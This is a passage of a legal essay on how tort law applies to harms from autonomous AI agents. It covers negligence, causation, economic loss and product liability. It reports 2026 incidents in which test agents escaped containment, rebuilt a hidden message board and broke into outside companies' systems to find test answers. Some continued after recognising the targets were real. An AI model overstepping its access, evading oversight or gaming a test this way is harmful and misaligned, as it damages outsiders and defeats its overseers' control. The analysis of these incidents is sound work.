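# How far existing law can reach harms caused by autonomous AI agents

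## What counts as an autonomous AI agent, and what must a victim prove?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an AI agent told to book a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays without anyone approving each step. When such a system harms someone, the victim usually has to rely on law made for people, companies and products. Most of it is tort law, which allows courts to order compensation for civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

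AI agents differ from other software by degree. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European policy think tank, treats a system as more of an agent the more loosely its user can state the goal, the more it can do in the outside world, and the more it adapts when circumstances change. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, likewise describe a range, from programs that call a few tools to general systems that plan, criticise and carry out their own work.

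The degree of autonomy matters because it affects who could have prevented the harm. Interface has proposed a scale of five levels, which courts are not bound to follow. It is modeled on British law for self-driving vehicles, which shields the occupant from liability while the car drives itself. At the two lowest levels the user would remain largely liable, and at the highest level the developer would bear more of the liability.

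Even a trivial task can involve several parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation system and took away another customer's place. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the AI agent; often one company supplies the model and another builds a product on it. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work for their own purposes, and the user is whoever gives it instructions. The man was both, but if an airline puts an AI agent on its website, the airline is the deployer and the passenger is the user. A tool provider supplies the software or service through which the agent acts, such as a web browser or a booking site. The customer who lost a place is the injured outsider, who has no contract with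 the developer and may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Calling an AI system an "agent" does not by itself make it one in this legal sense.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), staff were measuring how well several models could break into software. The models ran with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Each task asked an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents behind the incident were mostly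 stuck on those, and they went looking for the answers elsewhere.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity disabled the internal service that carried the messages. The security team closed a known hole and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know the message board existed, and by 8 July the agents had re-established it and were back on the internet.

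On 9 July an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Over the following days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. From 13 July they also gained access to OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". One agent noted in its logged reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. None of this helped with the test, because OpenAI's grading program did not check for what the agents were trying to obtain.

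Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose model had attacked it. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first notice to add that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

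The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

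In the most serious of the three intrusions, a model accessed credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. The model in those runs recognised that the target was real and carried on. In the second case, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company the model had not targeted. In the third, a newer model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

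### Three routes to compensation

If Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for the clean-up, the most familiar route would be fault, which usually means negligence. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this led to harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. It could point to the sightings in late May and ask why the tests resumed in July. Fault also covers a deployer's own carelessness in choosing or supervising the system it uses.

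Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. In US law, it applies mainly to defective products and abnormally dangerous activities. Hugging Face would not have to show what OpenAI should have done differently, but it would have to persuade a court that strict liability applies. That would be hard because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release is not a typical product.

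The third route is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer is liable for torts an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful, but is generally not liable for those of an independent contractor. Hugging Face would have to argue that OpenAI's relationship to its AI agents is roughly like an employer's relationship to its staff. A claimant can plead more than one route in the same lawsuit.

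Whichever route the victim takes, the harm has to be one that courts recognise. Courts readily recognise bodily injury and property damage. Interface lists several harms that are harder to claim for, including violations of fundamental rights, purely financial losses such as earnings from a job someone never got, and harms such as misinformation that are visible only across a whole population. Judging by its disclosure, Hugging Face's costs were staff time, specialists' fees and rebuilt machines, which are closer to purely financial losses. The customer who missed a fitness class lost very little that a court would value in money.

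The victim must also show that the defendant breached a duty, or that a rule makes the defendant pay without any breach, and must then connect the defendant to the harm. The victim normally bears the burden of proof, which in an ordinary US civil case means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. The connection can be hard to trace with AI agents because several companies may be involved. One may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third built the software that links it to outside tools, and the agent may have passed part of the job to other agents. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. It does not defeat every claim. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining how the software works.

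The Hugging Face case is unusually easy on this point because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and it has published a detailed account of what its models did. The Anthropic incidents are slightly harder because Irregular supplied the environment, and each company could argue that the other should have checked the connection. A case would be much harder if a business built an AI agent on a freely available model, ran it in someone else's cloud and had it act on a customer's instructions.

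Finally, a victim must identify a defendant. For five days after disclosing the intrusion, Hugging Face could not have publicly named one, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know they had a claim. In both cases the developers provided the information. If the intruder had been an openly available model on an anonymous person's computer, the victims might never have received it.

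A victim cannot sue the AI agent itself. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can hold duties, own property and appear in court in its own name. No AI agent has that status, so it has no legal duty to breach and no assets from which to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a partial substitute, the "Fictive Approach", under which an AI agent's action breaks a law if a human who took the same action would have broken it. The paper notes that this test cannot work for a law aimed only at AI agents, since no human could violate it. A more immediate problem for a victim seeking money is that the test can establish only that something wrongful happened. A person or company must still be liable for it, and where none is, there is a liability gap.

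### The dispute over existing law

By September 2026, senior figures around the Trump administration were presenting liability as the main safeguard against dangerous AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In a television interview, he called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and ruled out any government "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wants to use product liability rather than official approvals to discipline the industry (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

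Outside government, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) supports their position. It argues that courts should apply existing principles of fraud, negligence and discrimination whether a human or a machine caused the harm, and that "the AI did it" is no defence. The administration was less keen on suing developers in March 2026, when its policy framework recommended that states should not hold them liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The two positions are compatible when a developer's own test goes wrong, but they conflict when a customer gives an AI agent a doubtful instruction and the agent goes further than the customer asked.

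Some critics doubt that the law Bessent and Sacks rely on would achieve what they promise. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, is critical of talk of machines escaping. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blames a company that disabled its own safeguards and built its containment badly, but still finds "no clear liability" for the harm to a third party. Her description of the failure, written a month before OpenAI's full account, fits what OpenAI later disclosed about the sightings in May. It fits less well with the previously unknown software flaws that the models found and used. A negligence claim could depend on how a court weighed those two sets of facts.

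Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no one ...". One reason is that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, also found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges regard the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, but Calo thinks liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing.

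Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September and called for new rules, a position at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Hawley and Murphy are trying to fix a hacking statute that requires a guilty mind, while Trahan's draft would also cover cases where a victim cannot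 prove negligence or where there was none.

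## Can negligence law hold developers and deployers responsible?

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach actually caused an injury, and that the injury was foreseeable enough for the defendant to be held liable. An AI agent's autonomy makes each of these elements somewhat harder to prove.

Courts have decided very few negligence cases against developers or deployers of autonomous AI agents. The most detailed prediction of how they will decide them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on unintended harm that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce, and a team of barristers drafted the statement, but it does not bind any court. The Law Gazette reported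 that the Taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence principles could not apply to AI failures. No English court seems to have applied them to one yet.

### Duty of care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care towards someone, and in the US a judge decides whether the duty existed. The victim does not need a contract with the defendant. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could owe a duty to people it had never dealt with if their injury was foreseeable. The same reasoning can protect a stranger whom an AI agent injures. The same court limited this duty in *Palsgraf* (1928), where a railway guard dislodged a package of fireworks and the explosion led to a distant bystander's injury. The railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger.

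An AI agent with internet access has no obvious zone of danger, since it can reach anyone with a networked computer. A judge could conclude that everyone online is foreseeably at risk, or could refuse to recognise a duty to so many people. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that states also treat foreseeability differently. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when deciding whether a duty exists, and leave it to the jury. In most states it remains part of the duty decision, and most judges there ask whether the particular injury was foreseeable.

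Abungu imagines a home-automation agent that turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. A judge who asks whether the developer could have foreseen that fire might dismiss the case before a jury heard it. Abungu wants judges to ask more broadly whether AI agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The proposal covers only personal injury.

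Negligence is harder to establish against developers of general-purpose models because they may not know what other businesses will build on them. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or that nobody had tested properly. A business that builds an AI agent on someone else's model is therefore a more likely defendant than the model's developer.

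According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce also thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a customer's misuse of its system unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce compares developers of general-purpose AI to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. Knife manufacturers also lose control of a knife once they sell it, whereas a developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers can monitor the agent and shut it down. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot do this.

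### Breach and the cost of care

Breach means failing to do what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A court can examine the moment an employee made a mistake, but there may have been nobody watching when an AI agent made one, so the court has to examine earlier decisions about which system to deploy, how thoroughly to test it, what it could do without permission and who could stop it.

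A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce expects English courts to consult industry guidance and expert evidence on these points. The Taskforce also thinks that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. That standard is easier to apply to a lawyer checking a draft than to an AI agent, because people use agents to avoid checking every step. A court would probably have to decide which steps were risky enough to need approval, such as paying money or deleting records. Not using AI could also be negligent, and one of the Taskforce's examples is a radiologist who does not use an AI system that could have detected a patient's cancer.

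American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If a precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

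Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million. A $200,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $100,000. The safeguard costs less than the $900,000 of expected loss it would prevent, so the developer owes potential victims a duty to install it and is negligent if it doesn't.

An expected loss of $100,000 remains. If eliminating it would cost another $150,000, reasonable care does not require the developer to spend the money. If the accident then happens, the victims lose $50 million and have no claim in negligence, because the developer took all the care it owed them. Matthew Lavy, who led the Taskforce's drafting team, acknowledged this problem when presenting the statement. The Law Gazette reported that harm from a reasonable, careful deployment was one of the "liability gaps" raised in the consultation.

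Real cases rarely come with such figures, and nobody may know them for a new AI agent. But the formula still helps show where OpenAI is vulnerable over the Hugging Face incident. The obvious precaution was to keep the tests paused after 4 July until someone found out why agent activity had disabled an internal service. The burden would have been delayed test results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the delay would have cost OpenAI $1 million and an escape could foreseeably cost outsiders $20 million. The pause would then have been worth its cost if it lowered the chance of an escape by more than five percentage points. Given the sightings in May and the reduced safeguards, a jury could easily find that it would have done so.

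OpenAI could reply that it did respond, that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, and that the people leading the response had not heard about the message board. The last point would probably not help much, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A public interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the attack, alleging that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

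The size of the loss also counts against OpenAI. The formula uses the losses a reasonable company would have anticipated, which may be larger than the actual losses. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the consequences were limited at Hugging Face but could have been much worse at a hospital or a power grid.

Calling the agents "rogue" can draw attention away from these decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may build the company's defence for it. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. The most useful evidence they could obtain for a negligence claim is a record of what managers knew in early July and what a longer pause would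 have cost.

### Are AI agents ordinary products?

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, believes that courts can treat AI agents much as they treat other products. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a sufficiently new technology needs new law. Every product fails sometimes. Developers can reduce an agent's errors with better data and more training, but each further improvement costs much more than the last, so courts cannot sensibly demand perfection. The same is true of cars and medicines, and courts have long decided how much care their makers owe.

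Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply, because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through the price. Users should bear more of the responsibility when they understand the risks. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway is better placed to avoid the harm than the company that sold it. Users of very complex systems cannot judge the risks in this way, so responsibility should stay with the developer.

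The comparison with products works well for deciding what developers should do, but Herbosch accepts that it is less helpful to a victim trying to prove that they failed to do it. An outsider may be unable to tell a carelessly built AI agent from a well-built one that made an unavoidable mistake. Unless the law makes proof easier, victims will bear the loss and developers will have less reason to invest in safety. This is partly why Herbosch regards product liability as the better route against developers in many cases.

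Herbosch also limits this conclusion to the AI agents of 2025 and leaves open whether fast progress will require more fundamental reform. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems a few months later found and exploited unknown flaws, which most ordinary products cannot do. The comparison with ordinary products could still hold, but earlier product cases would give a court less guidance.

Other scholars think opacity could defeat many claims. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose work Abungu discusses, argue that a claimant must find the root cause of a malfunction to prove a breach. If nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its decision, the claim will probably fail. Their argument is strongest where the fault lies in the model's training, and weaker where a company gave an AI agent too much access or ignored a warning. A claimant can prove either of those from emails and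 access logs without knowing how the model works internally.

Negligence can also be harder to prove when several parties share control of an AI agent. American courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if that kind of accident does not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. When control is shared, each party can argue that the accident is not evidence of its own carelessness in particular.

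### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant who proves a breach can get compensation only if the breach caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. An AI agent can act differently when given the same instructions twice, so nobody can say for certain what it would have done with the missing safeguard in place. Experiments can help, and A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce suggests simulations comparing a system's behaviour under different inputs or guardrails. For example, an expert could run an agent several hundred times with the safeguard and several hundred times without it.

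The result would be a frequency, which may be enough to prove causation. In the Hand example, the safeguard would have prevented nine out of ten accidents. If the developer left it out and an accident followed, the omission more likely than not caused the harm, and the victim could recover the full $50 million.

Suppose instead that the $200,000 safeguard would have cut the risk from 2% to only 1.2%. The developer would still be negligent for omitting it, because it would have prevented $400,000 of expected loss. But it would have stopped only 40% of accidents, so a victim who has to show that the omission more likely than not caused the harm would recover nothing.

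One possible answer comes from medical malpractice law. When a doctor's carelessness deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award a share of the damages proportional to the lost chance. Herbosch proposes extending this approach to AI, which in the example would give the victim 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. This would be a real change, since some American states reject the approach even for doctors.

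English courts can also help a claimant who lacks evidence because of the defendant's fault. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not measured the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that courts may do the same when a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs and did not. Developers and deployers therefore have a reason to keep good logs, although claimants may also use those logs to prove their case.

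Where science cannot show what caused the harm, the claimant may be able to rely on *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and medical science could not establish which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks a court might adopt a similar solution because AI is opaque. But English courts have not applied the *Fairchild* rule outside personal injury, and that limit would exclude most of the harm an AI agent does through software. The European Union considered a broader remedy, a presumption that a proven fault caused the harm, but did not adopt it.

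The defendant may also argue that the AI agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. In comments on the Taskforce's work, APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, warned that a court might treat what a system had learned for itself as a new intervening act, which would leave injured people in a "justice gap". According to Mandagere, the Taskforce responds by comparing the system to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually remains liable for what the child does with it, even if the child acts deliberately. The comparison suits AI agents well, because in both cases care is necessary due to the independent behaviour.

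### Does unpredictable behaviour defeat foreseeability?

Foreseeability also matters when the court decides whether the harm was too remote from the breach, a question American lawyers call proximate cause. The harm usually has to be of the same general kind as the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless, but it can happen in an unexpected way. Abungu cites a case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. In another case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, who also won on this point.

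The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that AI could defeat this test because AI models find patterns that people cannot see and reach solutions that people would not think of. Bathaee asked how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its own creators cannot. Herbosch replies that, for existing systems, the type of output is generally foreseeable even when a particular output is not. One of Herbosch's examples of a known failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect it again. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they looked for the answers to a test instead of solving it. Their method was new, but AI researchers had been describing this kind of shortcut for years. Booth notes that researchers had also long worried about a loss of control.

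Abungu goes further and argues that unpredictability should count against developers, because they chose to build systems that are accurate and efficient but hard to interpret and should not benefit from that choice when someone is hurt. But developers had less choice than this suggests. Abungu also describes how far researchers still are from understanding large neural networks, so a developer could not simply have built an equally capable system that people could interpret, though it could have decided not to give an opaque system control of a stove.

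The result will often depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. "An AI agent under test broke into another company's computers" sounds foreseeable, while "an agent used an improvised message board and an unknown flaw to look for test answers on Hugging Face" does not. No rule determines which description a judge should use. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, point out that it is unclear how courts will decide. Two judges could easily disagree about the same accident.

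The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. According to Mandagere, it also accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. These positions are compatible because they concern different stages of a claim. The kind of harm may be foreseeable even though no reasonable developer would have known how to prevent it, in which case there was no breach.

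Cutting an AI agent off from the internet, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does will prevent many failures that nobody predicted. A developer that omitted these precautions could not easily excuse itself by saying that the failure was a surprise. This argument may get harder for victims to make as AI agents become more autonomous. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce itself acknowledges that courts may then struggle to impose liability on AI providers without developing the existing law.

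California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make anyone liable, though. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground of liability, and the defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a case like Hugging Face's, AB 316 would bar OpenAI's weakest argument, that the agent acted by itself, but would leave its better arguments on those issues. A developer could still argue, often with the same witnesses, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

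### When several companies contributed

Suppose a developer's AI agent tends to ignore spending limits, a deployer gives it access to a bank account without testing it, and a third party loses money. Each company's carelessness is a cause under the "but for" test, because the loss would not have happened without it. Under the traditional American rule of joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which must then try to recover a share from the other. This protects the victim when one of the companies has no money.

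Many states have limited the rule. In California, defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

Under English law, a court may also hold a company liable for materially contributing to harm that several wrongdoers caused together, even if the claimant cannot show that any one wrongdoer's conduct was necessary for the harm. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce added this point after its public consultation. A company that has to pay the victim can claim a contribution from the other wrongdoers.

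A deployer often has to accept the developer's terms, which may exclude the developer's liability. A business that builds on someone else's model can therefore be liable to its customers but have no claim against its supplier. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Such terms do not bind an injured person who never agreed to them, so that person can still sue the developer in negligence. They may nevertheless sue the deployer first, since its careless choices are easier to see and prove.

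A negligence claim is even harder to win when the victim does not know which company's system did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court ruled that each had to prove he was not responsible, and that both were liable if neither could. This rule could help a victim who has narrowed the source of an attack to two careless companies.

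The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug made by many companies, and decades later nobody could tell which company had made her pills. The court allowed the claimant to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its share. This rule, known as market-share liability, is a poor fit for AI agents. It worked for DES because the pills were made to the same formula and carried the same danger, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. A company with half the market may have produced far fewer than half the dangerous agents. Many states have also refused to adopt the rule.

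### The rule against recovering purely financial loss

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than it protects their money. Under the economic loss rule, a victim who has suffered no injury or property damage usually cannot recover lost income or extra expenses from a careless stranger. Judges fear that one mistake could otherwise produce an endless series of claims. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, nearby businesses sued the gas company for lost earnings. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected those claims, although the harm was easy to foresee.

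There are exceptions where the parties have a special relationship. In California, this generally means that the defendant was carrying out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. Under English law, the test is whether the defendant voluntarily assumed responsibility towards the claimant. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the Taskforce expected in its draft statement that AI cases of this sort would mainly involve professional advice or statements made by systems such as chatbots.

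The rule matters more for AI agents than for most other technologies because agents act through software, so their mistakes tend to cause missing payments, cancelled bookings and lost business. A client who hired the deployer can sue for breach of contract, but a stranger has no contract to rely on. The man whose AI agent allegedly took another customer's place in a fitness class may have been careless, and he could easily have foreseen that another customer would be affected, but losing the place caused that customer no physical damage.

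Hugging Face would have a somewhat better argument, because OpenAI's agents took control of one of its servers and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines. It could describe this as damage to property and claim the cost of repairs. OpenAI would reply that the hardware still worked, and courts have disagreed about whether interference with data or software counts as physical damage. Hugging Face would have difficulty using the special-relationship exception, because OpenAI was not running its tests for Hugging Face's benefit. A judge who classed the whole clean-up bill as financial loss would probably dismiss the negligence claim, however careless the testing had been.

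## When does strict liability apply to the maker of an agent?

Strict liability could make a developer pay for damage its AI agent caused even if the developer took reasonable care. A growing number of lawsuits against AI companies rely on product liability, one of the two main forms of strict liability in US law.

Modern product liability dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user on the head. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence, because it wanted manufacturers, rather than injured people, to bear the cost of injuries from defective products. Courts later extended the rule to bystanders, so a victim need not have bought the product. But the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury or damaged property other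 than the product itself. Like negligence, product liability usually does not cover purely financial loss.

### Is an AI agent a product?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things also count as products if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. AI agents are not tangible, and US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, as Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer could also argue that its customers never receive the model, because they pay to send instructions to a computer that the developer runs.

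Courts also distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms that were poisonous. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges consulted about bail was not a product. That algorithm gave a judge information, and the judge decided what to do. An AI agent that turns on a stove by itself is more like a faulty thermostat, because it acts without a person making the decision.

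The leading ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability could not apply because the app was software rather than a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not insofar as they concerned ideas or expression in the conversations.

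Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In July 2025 the court refused to let the company appeal early, according to the National Law Review, and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, and a settlement creates no precedent.

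Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as part of a wider trend in which judges look at how a digital system works and how its maker designed it. California courts are more divided. In K.G.M., a case about social media's alleged harm to a young user, the judge decided that social media platforms are not products, so the jury never considered the product claims, although the plaintiffs won in negligence (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). Other California courts have disagreed. SCOCAblog argues that courts should decide the question on policy grounds, since judges created product liability to deal with the dangers of their time. That is a fair reading of *Greenman*, but it lets each trial judge weigh the policy differently.

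The split in California could matter more to OpenAI than *Garcia* does. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated a group of state lawsuits against the company, including several over suicides. The National Law Review counts twelve. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without properly testing how its "sycophantic design", a tendency to flatter and agree, would affect people's mental health. The Superior Court's order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but Murphy did not decide that ChatGPT is a product. Coordination only saves courts from handling similar cases separately.

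Later developments have also been procedural. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide. The dispute was about whether a federal court should wait for a related state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In October OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

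OpenAI's argument about information is much weaker for an AI agent than for a chatbot. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer is complaining about what the agent did, not about an idea or expression. Most harm from AI agents would count as a design problem under the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*.

Victims can also look to *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), in which a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Haykel describes this as the first time an American jury had held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot-related crash, after years in which Tesla and Uber avoided liability in most such cases. The verdict shows that jurors can find fault with an automated system even when a human was also careless. It does not help settle whether software is a product, because a car obviously is one.

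Product liability would not cover some AI agents even if every court followed *Garcia*, because it applies only to companies that sell or distribute products commercially. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, identifies problems in applying it to models that a developer uses internally, shares privately or releases openly, and to the storage and transmission of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Hugging Face would face the internal-use problem in a product claim against OpenAI.

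### What makes an AI agent defective?

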